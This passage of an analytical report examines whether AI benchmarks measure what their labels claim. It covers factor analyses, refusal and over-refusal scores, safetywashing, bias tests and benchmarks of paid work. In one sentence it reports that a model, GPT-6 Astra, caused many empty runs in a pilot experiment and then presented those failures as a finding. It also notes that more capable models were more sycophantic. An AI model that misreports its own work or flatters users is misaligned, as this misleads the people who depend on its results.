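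A list of factors can leave out abilities that all the models share. Every model on these leaderboards can read an English question, and their scores would collapse without that ability, but reading produces no factor because they can all do it. Adding models that could not read English would probably produce a strong reading factor, even though the original models had not changed.

Human studies face the same limit, but the ADeLe Team argues that it does less harm there because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI populations change every few months, and the available benchmarks cover a narrow range. The team mainly blames these two problems for the conflicting factor counts. It similarly objects that a model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.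 The team's alternative rates the demands of each question in advance, so researchers can estimate one model's abilities without comparing it with others.

### What the factor predicts

The objection limits what a factor can show about any one model, but not its use for prediction, because a capability that all models share doesn't help forecast which of them will score higher. The general factor predicts scores well. The single number in Epoch AI's index closely reproduces most models' scores on the separate benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' results to forecast how stronger ones would do on complex tasks outside their original seven benchmarks, and these forecasts were more accurate than those based on model size or training computation.

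These successes mostly involve predicting benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. Kearns's 19 tasks came from one collection and were all multiple choice, so some of the prediction accuracy may reflect the shared format. The ADeLe Team doubts that factors found this way carry over to new benchmarks or to real use.

Maimon and colleagues had outside ratings for 13 of their models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. The average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those ratings, while the plain average of the task scores had a correlation of 0.86. One task, a test of questions that require combining several facts, reached 0.97, but it was the best of 44 and the researchers picked it out after seeing the results. With only 13 models, the gap between 0.73 and 0.86 could be chance, but these results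 give no reason to expect the factors to predict people's preferences better than simple averaging.

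## Fifty-six benchmarks grouped by the concept they claim to measure

Factor analysis groups benchmarks by their scores, and the analyst names the groups afterwards. A researcher can also start with the labels and check whether benchmarks that share a label rank models more similarly than benchmarks with different labels do. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Meera Desai and colleagues did this for eleven labels, using a method adapted from the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

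### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call every test a "trait-method unit". A multiple-choice history test measures both knowledge of history and whatever skill multiple choice requires, and a single score does not separate the two. They propose measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each and correlating every test with every other.

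Suppose researchers test a group of models on arithmetic and history, once with multiple-choice questions and once with written answers that a language model grades. The invented correlations below follow the pattern that supports validity. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which measure how closely a test's scores match when the researchers repeat it.

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | History, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | History, written |
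|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| History, multiple choice | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
| Arithmetic, written | 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
| History, written | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.70 and the two history tests at 0.65 despite their different formats, which is the convergent evidence. Both values exceed the correlations between tests that share only a format (0.45 and 0.40) and the correlation between tests that share neither subject nor format (0.30). The difference between 0.30 and 0.45 is roughly how much sharing the multiple-choice format raises a correlation. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to relate to one another in the same way under every method. Checking this requires at least three traits.

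If 0.70 and 0.65 changed places with 0.45 and 0.40, the tests would mostly measure how well a model handles a format. Campbell and Fiske found this pattern throughout the psychology of their time. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the ratings of these different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78. The ratings correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with word-association tests of the same traits.

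A test can also fail because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, while each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of a test of mental alertness. These correlations were no evidence of a separate social intelligence.

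### How the benchmarks got their labels

AI benchmarks don't cover every concept in every format, so Desai and colleagues compared averages over groups of benchmarks. They noted in a short phrase what each benchmark's makers said it measured, and gave benchmarks with similar phrases the same label. If HELM already had a category for a benchmark, they used that. This produced four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety concepts, including bias, refusal and over-refusal.

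Some of these labels are very broad. "Reasoning" covers grade-school math problems, law school admission questions, and a task in which the model fills in missing table entries.

The researchers ran 53 instruction-tuned models on the 56 benchmarks, with at most 1,000 items from each. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. They then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four, the best model was barely ahead of the median one. On the other four, the ranking of three models differed from HELM's, apparently because models lost points for the format of their answers. On bAbI, one of these four, the prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the prompt could not answer these correctly, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

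The remaining 48 benchmarks make 1,128 pairs, and the researchers computed a rank correlation for each. For each pair among the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, they also compared two assumptions using the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory. The first is that each AI model has a single ability for both benchmarks, and the second is that it has a separate ability for each.

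A model whose ability is 1 on benchmark A and −1 on benchmark B should answer 73% of items of difficulty 0 correctly on A and 27% on B. A single ability fitted to both benchmarks would be near 0 and predict 50% on each, so two abilities would predict the model's answers better. If the model were equally able on both, a second ability would not improve the predictions.

Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted both accounts to the rest, and measured how well each predicted the hidden ones. They used AUC, the chance that the fitted account gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The figures below are the average gain in AUC from using two abilities.

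| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Same capability label (average) | 0.012 |
| Same safety label (average) | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Knowledge and reasoning

The gain from a second ability was smaller for mixed pairs (0.011) than for pairs of reasoning benchmarks (0.016). If knowledge and reasoning were distinct in these models, the gain should be larger for mixed pairs than for pairs with one label. Rank correlations also showed little difference by label. Excluding summarization, which did stand apart, the average correlation between capability benchmarks with the same label differed by at most 0.01 from the average between those with different labels, both among the 27 models released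 before October 2024 and among the 26 released later.

Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor, which they name as a limitation. This matters less than one might expect, because a general factor that affected all benchmarks equally would raise the correlations within a label and between labels by the same amount and leave the gap between them unchanged.

The trouble comes when some benchmarks follow the general factor more closely than others. Suppose that every knowledge benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on it and every reasoning benchmark a loading of 0.7, and that a real, separate reasoning ability accounts for a further 14% of the variance in the reasoning scores. Then

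reasoning with reasoning: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.14 = 0.63

reasoning with knowledge: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

The two correlations are identical, so comparing them does not reveal the reasoning ability. With the general factor removed, the reasoning benchmarks still correlate with each other at 0.14 / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.27, while their correlation with the knowledge benchmarks falls to zero. The same could be true of the real figures, since the knowledge benchmarks correlate with each other much more strongly than the reasoning ones do. The researchers suggest subtracting the first principal component from every benchmark before comparing them. Until somebody does this, the result is that the two labels do not predict different rankings of models, which is already awkward for anyone who reports "reasoning" and "knowledge" scores as separate facts.

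### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed much less with each other than capability benchmarks did. Their average correlation within a label was 0.29 lower, and 0.38 lower among the newer models. Many of the correlations for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognizing unsafe text) were near zero or negative.

Campbell and Fiske list three possible causes of a low correlation between two tests of the same trait: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Noise can also lower the correlation, which is why they include reliabilities in the matrix. In this study, the sample of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, had only 30 items. A model that would solve half of all such problems could easily score 40% or 60% on a sample that small.

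Part of the problem with "bias" is clearly that the concept covers different things. One benchmark under that label, DiscrimEval, tests whether a model's decisions about people change with their race or gender. Another gives higher scores to models that treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model that always ignored group membership would do well on DiscrimEval and badly on the other, even if both benchmarks were sound.

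Also, the parts of some good measures need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five separate signs of a newborn's health. So they do not treat low correlations among safety benchmarks as evidence of poor construction.

When two tests disagree, psychologists usually compare both with an established, validated test to find out which is at fault. Few if any AI benchmarks have been validated in that way, so Desai and colleagues compare each benchmark with its whole group. This protects against one bad comparison, but if most benchmarks under a label shared the same flaw, the sound one would look like the outlier.

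### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refuses everything gets full marks on refusal benchmarks. These two groups were the most clearly separated in the study. The average correlation between them was −0.42, and pairs with one benchmark from each group gained 0.062 from separate abilities, more than any other combination of labels.

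But two separate traits should correlate near zero, and this correlation is strongly negative. It could equally come from one trait that the two groups of benchmarks score in opposite directions. The item-level test cannot distinguish these two explanations, because a shared ability in the Rasch model can only raise the chance of success on both benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and they reverse-coded the privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks when comparing them with capability benchmarks.

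Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found evidence that refusal and over-refusal benchmarks mostly measure a single trait. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard. All three loaded on one factor, which the researchers call "refusal strictness", with OR-Bench-Hard loading in the opposite direction. Both kinds of benchmark are still useful, because a model that improves on both at once has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just stricter or laxer.

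Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that the Rasch model's assumption that all items discriminate equally does not hold in their data. On each of the eight benchmarks, some items separated models about ten times as sharply as others. This weakens the comparison between one ability and two. A benchmark with sharper items spreads the same ability over a wider range, so two sets of ability values can predict better than one even if both benchmarks measure the same thing. This matters for gains as small as 0.01 or 0.02, but the gain of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal is probably due more to the reversed direction.

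### Scoring format

Campbell and Fiske's worry about methods applies particularly to bias benchmarks, because several of them give separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial bias and gender bias, the gender score from one benchmark should agree with the gender score from another. Desai and colleagues found that it agreed far better with the race score from its own benchmark. The average correlation was 0.72 higher for scores that shared a benchmark than for scores that shared a target group. The schoolchildren's ratings showed the same pattern. If the cause were a general tendency in models to stereotype by both race and gender, scores from different benchmarks should also have agreed, and they largely didn't.

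To measure the effect of format more broadly, the researchers took all the benchmarks labeled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. They predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free text that must match a stored answer exactly, and free text that a language model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept, both statistically significant. When the researchers reduced format to whether a language model judged the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

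The last pair of numbers is weaker evidence against the concepts than it appears, because it rests on a lopsided set of benchmarks. Every benchmark in this analysis that uses a language model as judge is labeled refusal, and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, uses another format. The statistics can therefore hardly separate the effect of the format from that of the concept.

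The SG-Bench result favors the format explanation, since SG-Bench clusters with other multiple-choice tests and not with the other refusal benchmarks. But picking the right option from a list is also a different task from refusing a request, so the difference may lie in what the test measures and not only in how it is scored. A set that included reasoning benchmarks scored by a judge and several refusal benchmarks scored without one would separate the two explanations, which is the grid Campbell and Fiske asked for.

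The format effect does not seem to depend on which language model is the judge. The researchers re-scored four benchmarks with a different judge and got the same effect.

Format may also explain some of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' factors. AdvBench, a refusal benchmark, loaded with Health-ORSC, which concerns harm in health questions, rather than with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The researchers call their shared factor "contextual harm", but AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for fixed strings. The four benchmarks on the refusal factor all use language models as judges. With so few benchmarks, a factor for contextual harm would look the same as a factor for string matching.

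### Safety scores that follow general capability

In Desai and colleagues' data, ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more with capability benchmarks than with other safety concepts, but the difference averaged only 0.04, ignoring signs. An earlier study that directly examined the link with capability found much larger effects for individual benchmarks.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, the first principal component of its results on twelve capability benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K. This component captured 70.8% of the variance. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

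About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation with the capability score was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognize everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could raise such scores by training a larger model and then present the increase as progress on safety, the practice that the paper's title refers to.

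Other correlations were negative. More capable models were more sycophantic, or more inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer (−0.67). On WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, Ren and colleagues count ignorance as safe, and the correlations ran from −0.81 to −0.88. They do not regard such benchmarks as open to safetywashing, since more capable models score worse. The sign matters less for construct validity. A correlation of −0.88 means that the WMDP ranking is nearly the reverse of the capability ranking, so it contains little other information, though the absolute score may still be useful for judging how much a model knows about pathogens.

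Ren and colleagues stress that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good, since purely random scores would also have a low correlation.

Their neatest case is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Imagine a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ:

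0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

The Brier score is meant to test calibration, but it also reflects accuracy, so more accurate models tend to get lower, and therefore better, scores. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. A measure of calibration error alone, computed from the same answers, correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

### BBQ, a bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

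BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA (question answering), has a similar problem. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote 325 templates about documented stereotypes and expanded them into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In one template, a girl and a boy stay after the first day of middle school math to talk to the teacher. The model has to say who is bad at math: the girl, the boy, or unknown. The text doesn't include the answer, so "unknown" is correct. A longer version adds that the boy finds the class too easy and the girl is afraid of failing, so the correct answer is the girl. Other versions swap the two children or ask who is good at math.

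Parrish and colleagues count "unknown" as correct in the short version even if the stereotype has some statistical basis. Older people hear less well on average, but a reader can't infer from that which of two people in a story misheard something.

BBQ yields two scores: accuracy, and a bias score for how strongly the answers favor stereotypes. A more accurate model can also be more biased. On a test of 100 short questions and 100 long ones, a model that guesses at random among the three options gets about 33% right and shows no bias, because its errors fall on both people equally. A second model answers every long question correctly. It also correctly answers "unknown" to 80 of the short ones, but names the stereotyped person in the other 20. Its accuracy is 90%, and all its errors follow a stereotype.

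An earlier factor analysis hinted that accuracy on BBQ reflects something other than bias. In that analysis, which covered 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ had a loading of 1.01 on the reasoning factor and almost none on the other two, but there was no bias factor on which it could have loaded instead. Desai and colleagues therefore compared the two labels directly. They took BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with the other bias benchmarks, so a positive difference favors the label "reasoning". The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), and it was positive for both older and newer models.

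In one sample item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly and fails to notice that the answer isn't in the passage.

That explanation is plausible, but it covers only BBQ's short questions, which give too little information to answer, and Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that the long questions matter more. Scores on the long questions correlated with general capability at 0.77, and scores on the short ones at −0.37. The long questions state the answer, so they are close to an ordinary reading test. Parrish and colleagues included them to see whether a stereotype can override a stated answer, which they measured by comparing matched questions. The models of 2021 were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted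 it. A single accuracy figure hides that difference. Desai and colleagues' study averages BBQ accuracy over both halves, and running their comparison on each half separately would show which one produces the link with reasoning.

"Reasoning" may also be too specific a name for what BBQ accuracy tracks. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked the models similarly, and the general factor had not been removed from the data, so "general capability" fits the result equally well. The bias benchmarks agree so little with each other that almost any of them that tracked general capability would be closer to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks.

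However, the test supported OR-Bench's label as a measure of over-refusal. Its score was closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to reasoning, knowledge or comprehension benchmarks, by at least 0.52. A second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, was closer to knowledge than to bias, by 0.14. In it, models predict from a list of attributes whether a person earns over $50,000, and they are penalized if their predictions differ by race or gender. A model with more knowledge of real income gaps may therefore score worse. The evidence for DecodingTrust-Fair is weaker than for BBQ, because the researchers chose this hypothesis after seeing the benchmark's high correlations with knowledge in the same data.

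Developers mostly report BBQ's accuracy and not its bias score. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI used for the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one that Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

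## Benchmarks of paid work: two statistical tests and a comparison with real tasks

Some newer benchmarks are meant to show how well a model does paid professional work, so their labels matter more to a buyer than "reasoning" or "bias" does. Leaderboards list them in separate columns, next to tests of science and coding, and the rankings influence which models organisations buy. A separate column is useful only if it contains information that a general score misses. Zhu tested whether it does in two ways and got opposite answers.

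### What a model has to do

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked for the highest-earning knowledge work within them. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital. Workers supplied 30 tasks per occupation. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, note that these tasks require finished products, such as a legal brief, rather than only intermediate steps, such as the legal research. The leaderboard in Zhu's study reports GDPval as an Elo rating, which rises when judges prefer a model's work more often in head-to-head comparisons with other models.

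In Terminal-Bench, a model types commands into a computer's text interface to complete technical tasks, and its score is the share it passes. In the τ-Bench (tau-Bench) family, the model talks with a simulated user over several turns and changes records in a database. It succeeds if the final records and the required confirmations match a goal that complies with the company's policy. In τ³-Banking, one member of the family, the model must work out the rules from a large collection of a bank's documents.

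The work benchmarks differ from most others on the leaderboard in format as well as subject. Their tasks take many steps or produce work that judges compare, while the others score a single response.

### The snapshot and the plan

Zhu used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Artificial Analysis runs every model itself under the same conditions, so the scores are comparable across companies. The snapshot lists 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu dropped benchmarks and configurations with too few scores, which left 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. Four of the twelve concern work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The other eight cover subjects such as graduate-level science, research physics, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, mostly because three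 of the work benchmarks had been run on few models. Both tests use those 96 configurations.

The twelve benchmarks have an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the work benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. This makes a separate capability for work seem doubtful, but a strong general factor can hide a smaller one specific to work.

Zhu wrote down four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance:

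- The first factor carries more than half of the variance that the benchmarks share.
- Release date explains at least 30% of the variance in that factor, and adjusting for date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points.
- After the adjustment, the four work benchmarks load at least 0.40 on a factor of their own.
- Several factors predict the work benchmarks better than one index does, with a 95% interval that excludes zero and an improvement on most of the four.

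According to the file records, Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. Zhu deposited the plan publicly only after that, and acknowledges that file records are weaker evidence than a registry's timestamp.

### Adjusting for release date

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two unrelated abilities that both improved during 2025 and 2026 will correlate across models from those years. Zhu therefore adjusts every benchmark for release date, as Kearns did for model size. The factor analysis uses the residuals, which measure how much better or worse each model did than others released around the same time.

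By the partial-correlation formula, two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79 with each other and each correlate at 0.70 with release date would still correlate at about 0.59 after adjusting for release date. As with size, the adjustment also removes real progress, because later models have better training. It is useful for choosing between models released around the same time, but less useful for measuring progress over time.

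To measure how much release date contributes to the general factor, Zhu extracted three factors from the unadjusted scores. Their squared loadings summed to 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32, so the first factor accounted for 7.79 / 10.45 = 74.5% of the common variance, well above the first threshold. Release date explained about half of the variance in this factor, which met the first condition of the second hypothesis.

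After the date adjustment the first factor's share was 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, so Zhu reports the prediction of a drop of at least 15 points as failed. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so these data can't distinguish a large effect of date from none. The plan had originally called for one entry per model instead of one per configuration. On that basis the drop was 24.1 points, and the prediction would have passed. Zhu had also based the 15-point threshold on the idea that controlling for size cut the dominant factor in Kearns's data from 72% to 41%, and later recognised this as a misreading.

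### Do the work benchmarks form their own factor?

To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues of the real scores with those of random numbers in tables of the same size. An eigenvalue is the variance that one component accounts for, in units of a single benchmark's variance, so with twelve benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. A factor counts only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

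Parallel analysis kept only one factor in the unadjusted scores. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, and the second was 0.91, against 1.57. After the adjustment for release date, the analysis again kept only one factor. The work benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own, and the third hypothesis failed too.

Zhu considers the sample small for this test. A larger one would lower the threshold, since random eigenvalues approach 1 as the number of models grows, but 0.91 is still below 1, so more models with the same correlations would not have produced a second factor in the unadjusted scores. The general factor is a bigger obstacle because it accounts for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance. A second factor would have to account for nearly two thirds of the remaining 2.47 to reach 1.57, so a modest but real capability would have little chance of being detected.

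Zhu also extracted three factors from the adjusted scores anyway. All four work benchmarks then load most heavily on the same factor, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. (Loadings can exceed 1 when the factors correlate, as these do.) The label "professional work" would not fit this factor well, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loads on it at 0.69, higher than two of the four work benchmarks. Terminal-Bench Hard also loads on it, at 0.82. Zhu classed that benchmark as scientific coding, although the plan had grouped it with the work benchmarks. Zhu treats the pattern as a hypothesis to test on new data.

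### Predicting a benchmark from the other eleven

For the predictive test, Zhu removed one benchmark, such as GDPval, and tried to predict the models' scores on it from the other eleven. One prediction used a single index, the average of the eleven standardised scores, and the other used each model's position on three factors. If a general score contained all the information in the other benchmarks that helps predict GDPval scores, the three factors should predict them no better than the single index.

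Zhu divided the 96 configurations into five groups, estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four of them, and predicted the scores in the fifth. Zhu repeated this for each group, so no configuration's score influenced its own prediction. This prevents three inputs from predicting better than one merely because they can fit more noise. The main results use ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and penalises large weights.

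The average alone predicted the work benchmarks very well, explaining 77% of their variance, while three factors explained 81%. On standardised scores, whose variance is 1, using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error from about 0.225 to 0.187. This reduction of 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) is roughly a sixth of the error left by the average.

| Benchmark to predict | Reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
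|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |

The gain was nearly the same (0.038) when each model appeared only once, and it was positive for any number of factors from two to five. The fourth hypothesis succeeded by the rule in the plan.

The result depends on the prediction method. Elastic net, another linear method, gave a gain of 0.036. Random forests and gradient boosting build a prediction from many yes-or-no splits, such as "is the first factor above 0.4?". With these methods, the three factors *increased* the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18, on all four benchmarks. These losses are about five or six times as large as the gain.

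The tree results probably reflect the methods more than the benchmarks. A tree sorts models into groups and predicts one value for each group, so it needs many examples to approximate a straight line, and there were only 96. The tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression even with the single index. Ridge regression with three factors predicted the work benchmarks most accurately, so those factors must contain some information that the average lacks. However, the plan had not specified a method, and a reader who had seen only the random forest results would have concluded the opposite.

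### How both results can be true

A capability can improve predictions without forming a detectable factor. Suppose that all twelve benchmarks load at 0.9 on a general factor, and that the four work benchmarks also load at 0.3 on a separate ability for work. That ability accounts for 0.3² = 9% of the variance in each of the four. The ability is real by construction, but it produces a second eigenvalue of only 0.37, far too small for parallel analysis to keep.

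Predicting one of the work benchmarks from the plain average of the other eleven leaves a squared error of 0.163. The best weighted sum puts extra weight on the three remaining work benchmarks, which share the separate ability, and leaves an error of 0.126. The reduction of 0.037 happens to match the figure Zhu found.

The example can also show whether a separate ability for work explains Zhu's gain. If only the four work benchmarks had something extra in common, better weighting would barely help to predict the other eight. In the example, the reduction for those eight is 0.004. Zhu's average reduction for them, using ridge regression, was 0.048, which is larger than for the work benchmarks, and seven of the eight improved. So the leaderboard contains more than one dimension, but the additional structure isn't specific to paid work. This supports Zhu's recommendation to publish separate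 columns for all the benchmarks, but it gives no special reason to trust the label on the four work benchmarks.

The predictive test also can't detect a capability that only one benchmark measures. If GDPval required a skill that none of the other eleven did, no combination of the eleven could predict that part of its score. The 19% of variance that remained unexplained could reflect such skills or noise. Similar benchmarks may also improve the predictions. When Zhu removed Terminal-Bench v2.1, Terminal-Bench Hard was still available to predict it. Zhu says that removing all four work benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it.

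Both tests use only scores from the leaderboard. If long tasks with tools all reward familiarity with a certain kind of software setup, that familiarity would improve the predictions just as a real capacity for work would. This is the method effect again, and ruling it out requires scores from outside the leaderboard.

### Predicting GDPval from cheaper benchmarks

Partly to reduce costs, Wan and colleagues built their own benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's occupations, with 50 prompts each. They estimate, with low-to-medium confidence, that expert review alone cost about $566,000 for GDPval, assuming that each task was reviewed five times and each review took 109 minutes. They estimate that their own prompts cost less than $1,000.

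To keep costs down, they had GPT-5-mini play a worker with a made-up employer and career, and asked it for a prompt that had saved the worker a given share of the time on a task, starting at 90–100%. A stronger model checked that someone in that job would really do the task and that the prompt contained everything needed to answer it. If the prompt failed either check, they asked for one with a smaller time saving. A language model then judged answers to the prompts against those of a reference model, o3-mini.

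Across ten models, scores on these benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupation. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic capability benchmarks did, but only seven of nine results were statistically significant. With ten models, the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.67 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, and testing more occupations reduces this uncertainty only to a limited extent because every test uses the same ten models. The models also range from small, cheap ones to 2025 flagships, so general capability alone would produce a substantial correlation.

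Another result from Wan and colleagues casts doubt on the occupational labels. They also built benchmarks for single work activities, such as maintaining medical records. For 20 activities they had two versions, one with invented prompts and one with prompts that people had sent to chatbots. The two versions correlated at 0.67 on average, while benchmarks for *different* activities, both with invented prompts, correlated at 0.86. This fails Campbell and Fiske's standard, because sharing a source of prompts made two benchmarks agree more than sharing an activity did. Real prompts may be noisier, which would lower the first figure. But before treating the benchmark for accountants as a measure of accounting, one would want to know whether it predicts GDPval's accounting scores better than the benchmark for nurses does.

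### Epoch AI's own work as a criterion

GDPval is itself a benchmark, so predicting its scores well doesn't show that a model's work would satisfy an employer. To find out, Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, tested models on work from its own office. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in a first round in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

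The score is the share of items an output satisfied on a checklist, or rubric, of what Epoch would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

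Epoch tested six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two that lead the Capabilities Index. The index ranks models against each other, so first place doesn't show whether a model's work is good enough for a buyer to accept.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were close on the index, but the index can hide differences that show up on other benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but 164 and 167 on software engineering alone. Despite this reversal, the two models had the same average on Epoch's October tasks. A single pair of models is not enough to estimate how well the index predicts which of two models does better work.

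A tie over 11 tasks is also imprecise. If one model had met every item on a single task where it had met none, its average would have been 9 points higher.

The tasks are not a random sample of Epoch's work either. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could now usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the evaluation informative, but it makes the best models score lower than they would on all of Epoch's work. Some rubric items are also much easier than others, so completing 65% of the rubric may not represent 65% of the effort.

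The share of rubric items a model meets is also very different from the share of its work that is acceptable, because a model can meet most of the items on each task and still rarely meet all of them. If a task had ten items and a model met each one independently with a probability of 65%, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Even at 90% per item, it would do so only 35% of the time. Real items are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

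The Remote Labor Index uses the stricter measure. It consists of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and web app development, and people judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. When the benchmark was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5%.

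The ranking of models also depends on which work the testers choose. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, although they found it bad at software engineering. They object to GDPval's choice of occupations by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to have most of its effect in a few fields. Their own tasks come from eleven of these fields, including chip design, quantitative trading and biology. Epoch's tasks come from a research organisation that needs charts, reports and well-designed experiments. The same models could therefore rank differently on the two sets of tasks, even if each set accurately measures performance on the work it samples.

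## Medical exam scores and the results of people who ask a model for advice

Epoch AI could judge models on its own office work because its staff knew what they would accept from a colleague. An external criterion is harder to dispute when many independent people apply the same standard, which medicine comes close to providing. Most illnesses eventually get a diagnosis, and doctors can often agree on whether someone with certain symptoms should stay at home or call an ambulance. If a benchmark score measures how well a model can advise patients, people who consult a high-scoring model should more often identify their illness correctly and choose the right level of care.

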